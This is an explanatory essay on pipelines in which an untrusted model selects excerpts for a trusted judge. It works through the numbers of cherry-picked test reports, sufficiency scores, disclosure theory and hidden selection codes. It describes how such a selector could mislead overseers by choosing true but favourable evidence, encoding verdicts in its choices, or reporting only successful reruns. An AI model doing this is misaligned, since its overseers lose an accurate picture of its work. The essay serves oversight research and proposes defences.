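# Cherry-picked but sufficient evidence: when an untrusted model chooses what a trusted judge sees

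## A selector, a judge and a check that the excerpt suffices

Many systems built on language models split a decision between two parties. One model, the selector, reads a whole document or record and chooses which parts to pass on. The judge, which may be another model or a person, sees only those parts and gives the verdict. This saves the judge a lot of reading and leaves a short excerpt that anyone can inspect afterwards, but the judge knows the record only through the selector's choice.

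Suppose a firm has run 20 tests on a control system and wants to know whether the system is safe to use. A capable model, the selector, holds all 20 reports and shows the judge exact copies of four, each recording a pass. The judge rules the system safe. Everything the judge read is true, and four clean passes do support the verdict. The other 16 reports may also record passes, or several may record failures, but the judge would have seen the same four in either case. Cherry-picking means choosing true material because it favours one answer and leaving out material that favours another. People most naturally check whether an excerpt's quotations are genuine and whether they are enough to support the conclusion, and a cherry-picked excerpt can pass both checks.

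### Select, then predict

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the two-part design to explain text classifiers. A neural network could predict a reviewer's rating from the review quite accurately, but nobody could say which words the prediction depended on. They had one network choose words from the review and another predict the rating from only those words.

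They worked with beer reviews, whose writers had given separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The selector (their term is "generator") reads the full review and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per word. The judge (their "encoder") receives only the words marked with a one and predicts the rating. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the rating that the reviewer really gave, and computes a cost:

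cost = (prediction from the excerpt − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

The squared error penalises inaccurate predictions, the λ₁ term penalises long excerpts, and the λ₂ term penalises scattered words more than unbroken phrases. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ by hand. An average review has about 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ possible masks, which is too many to try. So the procedure samples a few masks per review, makes those with a low sum of the three terms more probable in future, and adjusts the judge on the same samples. The selector learns from this sum alone, without anyone marking the right words, that for a five-star rating on looks it should keep a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

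The method did well on the test its inventors chose. On about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled every sentence by topic, 96% of the words selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, against 81% for a rival method based on attention weights. But the test measures only whether the selector kept to the subject. If a reviewer admired the colour and disliked the foam, an excerpt containing either remark would count as precise. Ratings for different aspects of a beer also tend to rise and fall together, so words about smell could have predicted the appearance rating almost as well as words about appearance. To help the selector keep to the subject, Lei and colleagues trained it on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

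### What the design guarantees

The split design was attractive because it guaranteed that unselected text could not reach the judge directly, however complicated the judge was inside. Other explanations could not offer this guarantee. A common alternative, the heat map, colours each word by the weight the network gave it. But modern networks mix information from the whole text into their internal representation of every word, so a bright word may reflect something written three paragraphs away. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, and kept the split design because the snippet "was the only text available to the predictor".

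Their version also dropped joint training, which is unstable. One model learns the task on full texts and gives each word an importance score. A simple rule or a separately trained extractor turns the high-scoring words into a snippet, and a new classifier then learns the task from snippets alone. Because the parts are independent, a person can replace the classifier, as people did in a small study by Jain and colleagues.

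Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list uses for such an excerpt. A developer can tell whether an error came from the selector or the judge. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can dispute it by arguing that the selected words do not support it or by pointing to a passage that the selector ignored. Only someone who has the whole text can point to an ignored passage.

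The guarantee covers only the direct route. The selector has read everything, and what it read can still influence the verdict through its choice of excerpt. It may use a hidden code, which is a pattern of selection that reveals the answer regardless of what the selected words say. Or it may be dominant, meaning that it decides on an answer first and then picks text it expects will make the judge agree.

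### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two scores have become the usual way to measure how an excerpt relates to a decision. Write f(answer | text) for the confidence that the judge places in an answer after reading a text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the definitions in this form:

sufficiency = f(answer | excerpt) − f(answer | whole)

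comprehensiveness = f(answer | whole) − f(answer | whole without excerpt)

Sufficiency is near zero when the judge is about as confident from the excerpt as from the full text, and above zero when it is more confident. Comprehensiveness is high when removing the excerpt makes the judge's confidence fall sharply. In an example that Hsia and colleagues use, a model is 0.7 confident that a two-sentence film review is positive, and 0.4 confident once the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.65, sufficiency would be −0.05. The "answer" in both formulas is the one the judge gave on the full text, which may be wrong.

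Papers still use both sign conventions for sufficiency. *ERASER*, the benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) that made these scores standard, reverses the subtraction above and defines sufficiency as the confidence on the whole minus the confidence on the excerpt. The loss of 0.05 above is then a score of +0.05, and lower is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows this older convention and reports a sufficiency of 1.003 for its span highlights, which is better than the 2.615 for spans picked at random.

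An excerpt can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. This is common with ordinary documents because they repeat themselves. When Hsia and colleagues used the top-scoring tenth of the words in film reviews as the excerpt, their classifier was on average 86% confident from the excerpt and 78% confident from the remaining text. Excerpts chosen by people can also be sufficient but incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues note that the passages people mark as the reason for a label are enough to justify it but do not necessarily include all the relevant evidence, and for some of their datasets they had to commission another round of annotation to get the rest. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, encountered the same problem because a search for a short, sufficient excerpt settles on the smallest set of strongly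 indicative words. To recover the remaining evidence, they had to add a separate penalty whenever the leftover text still pointed to the same answer.

Both formulas assume that the judge can read the whole text, which is easy when a research classifier reads a film review. When a pipeline exists because the record is too long for the judge, f(answer | whole) is unavailable, so comprehensiveness cannot be computed and only f(answer | excerpt) remains. Sufficiency then means that the excerpt alone leads the judge to the stated answer with high confidence, which may well be true of four passing test reports.

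### Trusted and untrusted

Lei and colleagues had no reason to distrust their selector, because they trained it only to bring the judge's rating closer to the true one and to keep the excerpt short and unbroken. There is reason for distrust when the selector is a capable general model whose aims nobody has established. The vocabulary for that case comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied this theory to neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They train the verifier to give the correct answer and the prover to get one particular answer accepted, whether or not it is correct.

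A trusted judge is one that its operators believe is not trying to deceive them. It may still judge badly because it knows little about the subject or is easy to impress. An untrusted selector is capable and may have its own aims. The label is a precaution; a bank likewise restricts and logs its employees' access even when it hasn't caught anyone stealing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends handling a possibly misaligned model "similarly to an untrusted insider". An untrusted selector can do damage without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that the framing of truthful evidence affects how an overseer interprets it, so an oversight procedure can verify the right proposition and still leave the overseer with an interpretation that the model chose.

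In research on supervising strong models with weak judges, "consultancy" means that one model alone argues or selects evidence for an answer before a judge, and "debate" means that two models with opposed aims do this. The case of the 20 reports is a consultancy in which the judge asks no questions. Most everyday use of a chatbot is more or less a consultancy too. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. When reading experimental results, it matters that experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half the time, whereas the user of a deployed system doesn't know the proportion.

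### Where the arrangement occurs

Self-explaining classifiers, which return a label together with the words behind it, descend directly from the 2016 design. Some recent methods loosen that design. Brinner and Zarrieß, for instance, take an ordinary classifier that has already read the full text and then search for a mask that accounts for its decision. This removes the guarantee that the judge saw only the excerpt, so the case for the mask has to rest on sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead.

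Answers with quotations have the same structure, with the user as judge. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, GopherCite, which was trained to back each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page or a supplied document. Human raters checked sufficiency by marking an answer as supported if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". GopherCite writes its answer first and only then looks for a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their models could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

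The closest match is in experiments on AI debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The debaters or the consultant had the story, while the judge had a transcript of at most 900 words. A tool marked quotations in the transcript as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. Given just the question and two possible answers, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%, so most of what a judge could learn had to come from the debaters or consultant. Exact matching confirms that a quotation is in the story but doesn't show the judge its context. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced consultancy as a baseline, therefore includes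 a tip for judges to ask for the text surrounding a quotation.

Some experiments explicitly instruct the model to select evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the consultant's instructions say that the judge has limited access to evidence and direct the consultant to use its sources "strategically" to support its assigned side.

Researchers disagree about how far such experiments apply to AI oversight in general. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review the earlier studies and find that debate did better when the debaters held a text hidden from the judge, but had no consistent advantage over a judge answering directly when everyone had the same information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats the hidden text as an artificial barrier,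 which it probably is when the aim is to model supervising a mind that reasons better than its supervisor. But anyone who passes excerpts to a judge ordinarily works with this barrier, so the hidden-text experiments are more relevant to them.

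## What a passed sufficiency check does and does not establish

The case of the 20 test reports is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose the control system passes each test with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe, and that the results are independent given whether it is safe. Suppose also that the judge initially considers safe and unsafe equally likely, then reads four reports, all of them passes.

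If the four are a random sample, the judge can apply Bayes' rule directly. A safe system passes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.130. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.6)⁴, or about 5.1. Starting from even odds, the judge should give odds of 5.1 to 1 that the system is safe, which is a confidence of 84%. In a sufficiency check, the operator gives the judge the excerpt, the judge returns this 84% for "safe", and the excerpt passes if the operator had asked for 80%.

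Now suppose that the selector has read all 20 reports and chooses which ones to show in order to get the verdict "safe". It will show four passes whenever the file contains at least four, so the judge has to ask how likely the file is to contain that many. A safe system's file almost certainly will. An unsafe system passes 12 of the 20 tests on average, and it passes fewer than four in only about one file in 21,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.00005, and a judge who knows how the selector works should stay at 50%.

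Both judges read the same four pages and calculated correctly, but they made different assumptions about how the pages were chosen. The first assumed that four tests had been picked blindly and all had passed. The second assumed that the selector had searched the file and found four passes. A passed sufficiency check supports only the weaker claim that the record contains parts that, read alone, lead the judge to the stated answer. How strongly this supports the answer depends on how often such parts also exist in records where the answer is wrong.

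Even one spare report lets a selector weaken the evidence considerably. With exactly four reports in the file, the selector has no choice to make, and the ratio is 5.1. With five, the ratio falls to 2.7, and the judge should be only 73% confident. That confidence falls to 64% with six reports and 51% with ten.

### Asking for more than a false claim could supply

If the judge insists on more passes, the excerpt becomes informative again, because the file of an unsafe system will often not contain enough of them. These are the results of several possible demands on a file of 20 reports:

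| Passes demanded | Chance that a safe system's file has them | Chance that an unsafe system's file has them | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in "safe" if the selector delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.596 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.250 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.957 | 0.051 | 19 | 95% |
| 18 | 0.677 | 0.004 | 187 | 99.5% |
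| 20 | 0.122 | 0.00004 | 3,300 | 99.97% |

Demanding 16 passes works well here. The selector can nearly always meet this demand for a safe system and rarely for an unsafe one, so when it does, the judge ends up 95% confident that the system is safe. When it doesn't, a judge who is sure that the selector would have shown 16 passes if it had them should be only about 4% confident. Stricter demands give stronger evidence when the selector meets them, but they reject more safe systems. About a third of safe systems cannot produce 18 passes, and seven in eight cannot produce 20.

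The judge still has to do the right calculation. A judge who treated the 16 passes as a random sample would calculate a likelihood ratio of 657 and be 99.8% confident that the system is safe. How many passes the judge should require also depends on pass rates that the judge may not know. If unsafe systems passed 80% of their tests rather than 60%, they would yield 16 passes 63% of the time, and seeing 16 passes would make the judge only 60% confident.

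The general rule is to ask for evidence that the selector could not easily find if the claim were false. This rule can give very different results for the two sides of a question. Suppose the selector wants the verdict "unsafe" and shows four failures. An unsafe system's file contains at least four failures 98% of the time, while a safe system's file does so only 13% of the time. The judge's confidence in "safe" should fall from 50% to 12%. This selector is as biased as the one that looked for passes, and its excerpt is just as short, but the four failures are informative because failures are scarce in a safe system's file.

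Nobody has such probabilities for ordinary prose, but the question still makes sense. Suppose two firms dispute whether they reached an agreement, and the record is several years of their letters. The letters would contain friendly remarks whether or not the firms agreed. A sentence accepting the final terms would be hard to find if they had not, so an excerpt that contains one deserves much more weight than an excerpt of friendly remarks, even if a judge who reads them without other context finds both equally convincing.

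### How the two scores treat a bad file

Suppose the file contains 12 passes and 8 failures, the average result for an unsafe system. A judge who read everything would multiply 1.5 for each pass by 0.25 for each failure, get a ratio of about 0.002, and be almost sure that the system is unsafe. The selector shows only four of the passes. The next table compares this file with one in which all 20 tests passed, scoring "safe" as the answer. The judge is the trusting one, who updates on whatever reports it is given.

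| | 12 passes, 8 failures | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "safe" from the four passes | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Confidence from the whole file | 0.002 | 0.9997 |
| Confidence from the file without the excerpt | 0.0004 | 0.9985 |
| Sufficiency (excerpt minus whole) | +0.83 | −0.16 |
| Comprehensiveness (whole minus remainder) | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |

The cherry-picked excerpt has the better sufficiency score. Four passes from a spotless file make a slightly weaker case than the full file would, so that excerpt loses 0.16. When the four passes come from a bad file, they make a much stronger case than the full file would, and the formula counts the excess as a gain. An operator who ranked excerpts by this score would put the misleading one first.

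Comprehensiveness is near zero for both the bad file and the spotless one. In the bad file, this should worry the operator, because the judge's view of the whole file hardly depended on the excerpt. The spotless file scores just as low because its other 16 passes support the same conclusion without the four. A low score is therefore a reason to look further, but it isn't enough by itself to determine which kind of file the operator has. The two files differ in the judge's confidence on the whole file, which can be measured only if the judge can read all of it.

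With such a judge, the published form of the sufficiency score would also have revealed the problem, because the answer being scored would have been "unsafe", and an excerpt of four passes supports that answer very poorly.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies the same inflation in methods for explaining classifiers. Most popular methods score each word by its effect on one chosen answer, so words that count against that answer get low scores and are left out of the excerpt. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission based on the full hospital discharge note, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the excerpt omits "denies" from "pt denies chest pain". The paper proves that when a method picks words to fit the true answer, its excerpts can predict that answer better on average than the full record does, which is impossible if the words are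 chosen without using the true answer. Picking words to fit the model's own prediction removes this average advantage, but can still make the prediction look too certain in particular cases.

Their remedy is to choose the excerpt that keeps the judge's probabilities for all the answers as close as possible to what the full input would give. For the file with 8 failures, the best four reports to show are all failures, which put the judge at 0.004, close to the correct 0.002. Two passes and two failures would look fairer but would leave the judge at 0.12. A one-sided excerpt can therefore lead to the right verdict when a balanced-looking one would mislead. Whether an excerpt misleads depends on the rest of the file, which only the untrusted selector has read in the arrangement discussed here.

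### Evidence, and the fact that someone selected it

The two judges, at 84% and 50%, are answering different questions. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what a receiver would conclude if it assumed the sender had disclosed every result it obtained. The proper belief also accounts for how the sender decides what to disclose. Sufficiency, as people usually measure it, is a property of the naive belief.

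Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the distinction into a definition for machine learning. A selector is free of what they call label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(answer | selected parts) = p(answer | selected parts, and this selector chose them)

The left side depends only on what the parts contain. The right side also accounts for the fact that this particular selector chose them over the others. For the four passes, the left side is 84% and the right side is 50%, so the equation does not hold.

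Knowing about the selector takes information away in that case, but it can also add information, as an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues shows. Two independent digits are each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. The selector reveals the first digit when both are 1, the second digit when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. A reader who sees only that the first digit is 1 should think sums of 1 and 2 equally likely, but a reader who also knows the selector's rule can be certain that the sum is 2. The selector hides 62.5% of the digits on average, yet the informed reader gets every answer right because the choice of which digit to reveal, if any, encodes the sum. A selector can also learn this kind of correlation through training.

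Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids both problems exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the contents of the selected parts. A selector that looks for passes breaks this condition, because whether it shows report 7 depends on what it found in the other 19. If it shows the first four passes in numerical order, a judge who receives reports 3, 7, 11 and 15 can infer that the other eleven reports up to number 15 were failures.

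They also designed a selector that meets the condition. It uncovers the input in steps, bases each step only on what it has already uncovered, and may never hide any of it again. With the test reports, the selector would have to hand over every report it opened. Such a selector cannot cherry-pick, and in their experiments the method kept its excerpts short and its predictions accurate. But it gives up the main advantage of a capable selector, which is that it has read the whole record and knows where the important page is.

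### Reading silence as bad news

If the selector reads everything and chooses freely what to show, the judge's remaining defence is suspicion about what is missing. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how much protection such suspicion can give. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist who may withhold information but may not lie can mislead customers about a product. He concluded that rational customers' suspicion would make the monopolist disclose the truth.

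He explained the argument with boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a customer can infer that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller with the most apples speaks up to distinguish himself from the rest. The seller with the next most is then the best of those still silent, so he has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. Customers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller said, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

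*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a situation closer to that of a selector choosing from a file. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer decides how much to buy. Milgrom proved that if the buyer understands the salesman's motives and acts on what she learns, then in equilibrium he conceals nothing that matters to her.

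The proof relies on the salesman's option to report everything, which would give the buyer exactly the estimate of quality that the data justify. He will make some other report only if it leaves her with an estimate at least as high, so her estimates are never lower than the data justify. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average across all possible sets of data. Since her estimates are never too low and are right on average, they cannot be too high either.

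A judge could apply this reasoning to the 20 reports if the excerpt could be any length. The selector with 12 passes and 8 failures would show all 12 passes. The judge, knowing there are 20 reports, would count the missing 8 as failures and reach the correct confidence of 0.002 without seeing any failures. If the selector showed only four passes, the judge would count 16 failures and put the chance of safety at roughly one in a billion. Under these rules, holding back a pass does not help a selector get the verdict "safe".

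### What the argument needs

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may be able to rely on a single interested party if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. If the decision-maker lacks these advantages, adding competing parties does not generally make up for them, though it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Glazer and Rubinstein later analysed settings with a second speaker and with a judge who can check one point.

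Unravelling therefore occurs only if the judge knows what evidence the selector has, knows the selector's goal, and sets no limit on how much the selector can show. Few of these conditions hold when the selector works from a long record and the judge has limited time.

The limit on length causes the most obvious problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. In the equilibrium he found, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one she was shown. This assumption is informative when results are on a fine scale, but not when they are only passes and failures, because the worst result shown is then a pass and no result is better than a pass. The sceptical judge is therefore back at 50%. The selector can no longer prove its good faith either, because even with 20 passes it can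 show only four.

A one-line tally such as "12 of 20 passed" would fit within any limit, but the judge would need some way to verify it. The buyer in Milgrom's model can check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as easily as a fact about the product. An exact-match tool like the one Khan and colleagues used couldn't verify the tally, because there would be nothing to match it against.

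The judge must also know how much evidence the selector holds. Milgrom mentioned the case where the buyer cannot verify N and left it for others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) reviews their results. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the sender may have one piece of evidence or none, and the receiver cannot tell which. Senders with poor evidence keep quiet and look the same as senders who have none. Suppose, for example, that a record may include an independent audit, which passes safe systems with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.6. If the judge knows that there was an audit and the selector doesn't produce it, the judge should assume that the system failed, and confidence in "safe" drops from 50% to 20%. If there was only an even chance of an audit, the same silence lowers confidence to 44%.

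Gao's model deals with large data sets, such as those companies submit to regulators, where it is easier to verify that the data are real than that they are complete. The sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like the complete data set of a sender in a better position. If the judge does not know that there are 20 reports, the selector with 12 passes and 8 failures can show all the passes and one failure. This looks like the full record of a safe system that went through 13 tests, and a judge who took it as complete would be 97% confident that the system is safe. An unfavourable report in the excerpt is therefore not evidence that the selector has been candid.

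Some of the resulting harm falls on honest senders. In Gao's equilibrium, senders with little data or a good case disclose everything, but the receiver still suspects them, while senders with a lot of data and a bad case benefit from the receiver's confusion. The effect shrinks as the receiver becomes less uncertain about the amount of data, and with no uncertainty the receiver learns the full truth. An operator can therefore help by numbering the reports before the selector receives them and telling the judge the total.

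Numbering works for a fixed file, but it is harder when the selector can produce evidence itself, as when an AI agent can rerun a test and report only the attempts that went well. Dai and colleagues, motivated by drug trials, model a sender that runs one experiment in public and may then run more in private, disclosing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most five more, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running five uninformative experiments and disclosing them all, which uses up its capacity. The sender cannot prove this if the receiver does not know the maximum.

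How suspicious the receiver should be depends on what the sender could still gain. In their example, the receiver takes an intermediate action when good and bad are equally likely, and the action most favourable to the sender once the chance of good exceeds two-thirds. At even odds, the sender is tempted to run a decisive experiment in private and publish the result only if it is good, so the receiver has reason to suspect a hidden bad result when nothing more is published. If the public experiment has already raised the chance of good to three-quarters, the sender has nothing more to gain, so the receiver no longer has that reason for suspicion.

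Finally, the judge must know what the selector wants. Grossman's customers know that the seller wants a high price, so they assume low quality when he is vague. An untrusted selector might favour "safe" and hide failures, favour "unsafe" and hide passes, or do its job properly, so the judge has no single worst case to assume about the missing reports.

A judge that doesn't know how the selector chooses reports can still average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the selector picks reports at random and a 10% chance that it looks for passes. Four passes should then leave the judge 76% confident that the system is safe, instead of the 84% it would reach if it were certain that the selection was random. The probability that the selector looks for passes should also rise from 10% to 22%, because such a selector can almost always show four passes and a random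 one often cannot. If the judge had initially thought the two kinds of selector equally likely, it should end up 59% confident that the system is safe.

### When the best results are worth more than random ones

A judge who knows the evidence was selected is not always worse off. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares two ways of giving an evaluator the same amount of data. The evaluator sees either n random results or the n highest of a larger number k, selected by a biased sender. In the second case, the evaluator knows k and how the sender selects the results. One of the paper's examples is an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer.

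Whether the evaluator learns more from the best result than from a random one depends on the noise in the results. Each result is the true quality plus a random error. Choosing the highest result biases it upwards, but an evaluator who expects this can subtract the average bias. The comparison then depends on how much the top results vary. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that the maxima bunch together. The best of 20 results then has a standard deviation about half that of a single random result, so the evaluator learns more from it. The evaluator would learn the true quality exactly as k, the number of results to choose from, grew without limit. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose upper tail is thicker, the best of 20 has a standard deviation about a quarter larger than that of a single random result, and the evaluator learns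 less.

No result can be better than a pass on a pass/fail test, so once the selector can find four passes for both a safe system and an unsafe one, their best four results are identical. It therefore helps to ask for scores where the tests produce them. An unsafe system's four highest scores will usually be lower than a safe system's, so the judge can learn from them even when a biased selector picked them. To do this, the judge has to know how many results the selector chose from and roughly how the errors are distributed, and has to be right in assuming that the selector picked the highest scores. Passages of prose seldom come with a comparable scale.

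Di Tillio and colleagues also show that a length limit can help the judge. If the sender may show any number of results, unravelling returns and the evaluator in effect receives all of them, but then has to go through them all. When searching takes the sender little effort and the errors are normal or similarly thin-tailed, the evaluator does better by committing in advance to look at only one result. The sender then searches widely for a good one, and the evaluator benefits from the search without having to read everything. This is a reasonable economic argument for using a biased selector, provided that the judge knows the bias and can correct for it.

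### How sceptical judges are in practice

All these results assume that the judge reasons correctly about missing information, which people only partly do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a simple disclosure game where senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when the audience isn't suspicious enough. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender stayed silent, unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

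A judge can notice when a selector shows nothing, but when it shows four passes, the judge has to remember that they were chosen. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which an informed sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and it measures the effect of selection separately from that of concealment. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. This suggests that the theory is a fair guide to the direction in which people respond to selected evidence, but not that people discount the evidence by the right amount. The feedback that Jin and colleagues found to matter is also scarce in a working pipeline, where an operator seldom finds out what the judge would have decided on the whole record.

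## Testing whether the selector has already made the decision

A judge can correct for a selector's bias only if it knows how the selector chooses. An operator can try to find out by running the selector on many records and studying what it picks. Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups developed ways to do this, mostly on small classifiers of reviews and images, to learn whether a selector was gathering material for the judge or had already decided the answer itself. Their tests detect hidden codes fairly well, because a code works only on a judge that has learned it, but they are poor at detecting cherry-picking, which works on any judge.

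### A code needs a judge that has learned it

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X, a 2018 method that trains the selector and the judge together, on pictures of handwritten digits. The selector could show the judge only one of the 784 pixels in each picture, yet the judge named the right digit 96% of the time. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole picture and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer, and the judge had learned which positions stood for which digits.

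This code arises without anyone designing it, because joint training rewards the selector and judge for right answers and limits or penalises the amount shown, and a code gets the most right answers from the least material. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the full input determines the answer and has at least as many parts as there are possible answers, the best-scoring pair under a penalty on length shows at most one part. Nearly every document has enough sentences to meet the second condition. When the input leaves some doubt, the choice of parts can also encode the degree of doubt. A selector that shows four of 20 test reports has 4,845 sets to choose from, more than enough to signal a confidence to the nearest tenth of a percentage point.

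The code doesn't help a judge that never learned it. When the researchers gave the same single pixels to a judge trained separately on randomly chosen pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Cherry-picking needs no such preparation, because the selector relies on what the reports ordinarily mean. Four genuine passes make a control system look safe to any competent reader, including one who has never dealt with this selector. Separate training therefore removes the code but does not prevent cherry-picking.

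*Don't be fooled* supports this experimentally. Jethani and colleagues tested seven common methods that score each part of a record by its effect on one chosen answer. They gave the methods the true answer and scored the resulting excerpts with an evaluator trained only on randomly selected parts of records. For heart traces, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes alike, many of the methods produced excerpts from which the evaluator predicted the true answer better than it could from the complete record. Errors in the evaluator could account for some of this gain. But the gain was smaller for two methods built to respect the probabilities of all the answers, which suggests that most of it came from choosing parts to suit the answer.

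A separately trained judge can still learn the selector's habits. Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, avoids joint training, but its final classifier still learns only from the selector's snippets. If the snippets for negative reviews tend to come from the last paragraph, the classifier can learn that pattern. A judge trained on random selections can't learn the selector's habits, and neither can a person or a general-purpose model that has never had feedback on this selector's excerpts.

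### Deciding first and excerpting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020, revised 2021) called an excerpt a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They described three forms. In the first, the mask alone reveals the verdict, as when the selector highlights the beginning of the text for one verdict and the end for the other. In the second, the selected tokens encode the verdict by an arbitrary rule, such as commas for one verdict and full stops for the other, or the number of capital letters. In the third, the selector withholds everything that suggests any other verdict, and the judge falls back on the one that remains. The second form can arise by accident, even in clean data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) points out that if a selector happens to include a full stop only in positive reviews, it has itself created the correlation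 between full stops and positive reviews.

A dominant selector need not use any of these tricks. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector learned what to show from highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as their reason. The selector then decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but shows the judge "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict, but nobody could guess this from the excerpt. A judge trained jointly with the selector can rely on "disappointed" as much as the selector relied on "Iran", because the selector shows that word only after deciding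 on "negative".

Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. The reviewer finds it nice and sturdy but rather expensive for a piece of plastic, with clamps that tend to fall off. Two imaginary systems both return "positive". The first shows its judge only the word "nice", and the second shows a selection that reads like a summary of the review. In the first system, nobody can check a claim that the product's sturdiness had no influence on the verdict, because the selector may have weighed the sturdiness before choosing the word. The summary seems to offer a better basis for checking, but the second selector may also have decided first, since nothing in the design prevents it.

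On their account, people read more into a highlight than the system can guarantee. A reader may take it as evidence, meaning text that supports the decision, is enough to reach it, and that the model looked for after deciding. Or the reader may take it as a summary, meaning text that the model chose before deciding and without regard to the answer, and that contains everything the decision drew on. When the selector and judge have both trained on the task, the design guarantees none of these properties. It would surprise almost anyone that the pattern of highlighting may have been enough for the judge to decide, and that the highlighted text may explain nothing.

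A cherry-picked excerpt meets every condition for being evidence. The four passes support the verdict "safe", they are sufficient for a trusting judge, and the selector looked for them with that verdict in mind. The harm comes from reading them as a summary of the 20 reports. In Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, the judge decides from the full text before the selector looks for support, so the excerpt is offered as evidence rather than as a summary.

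*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily someone could build a dominant selector on purpose. An ordinary black-box classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then passes on the first word of the review if the decision was "positive" and the first two words if it was "negative". A new judge learns to reproduce the classifier's decisions from these excerpts. It should be about as accurate as the black box, since it only has to distinguish one word from two. Demanding a fuller excerpt would not help, because the selector could add all the relevant text and keep the cue.

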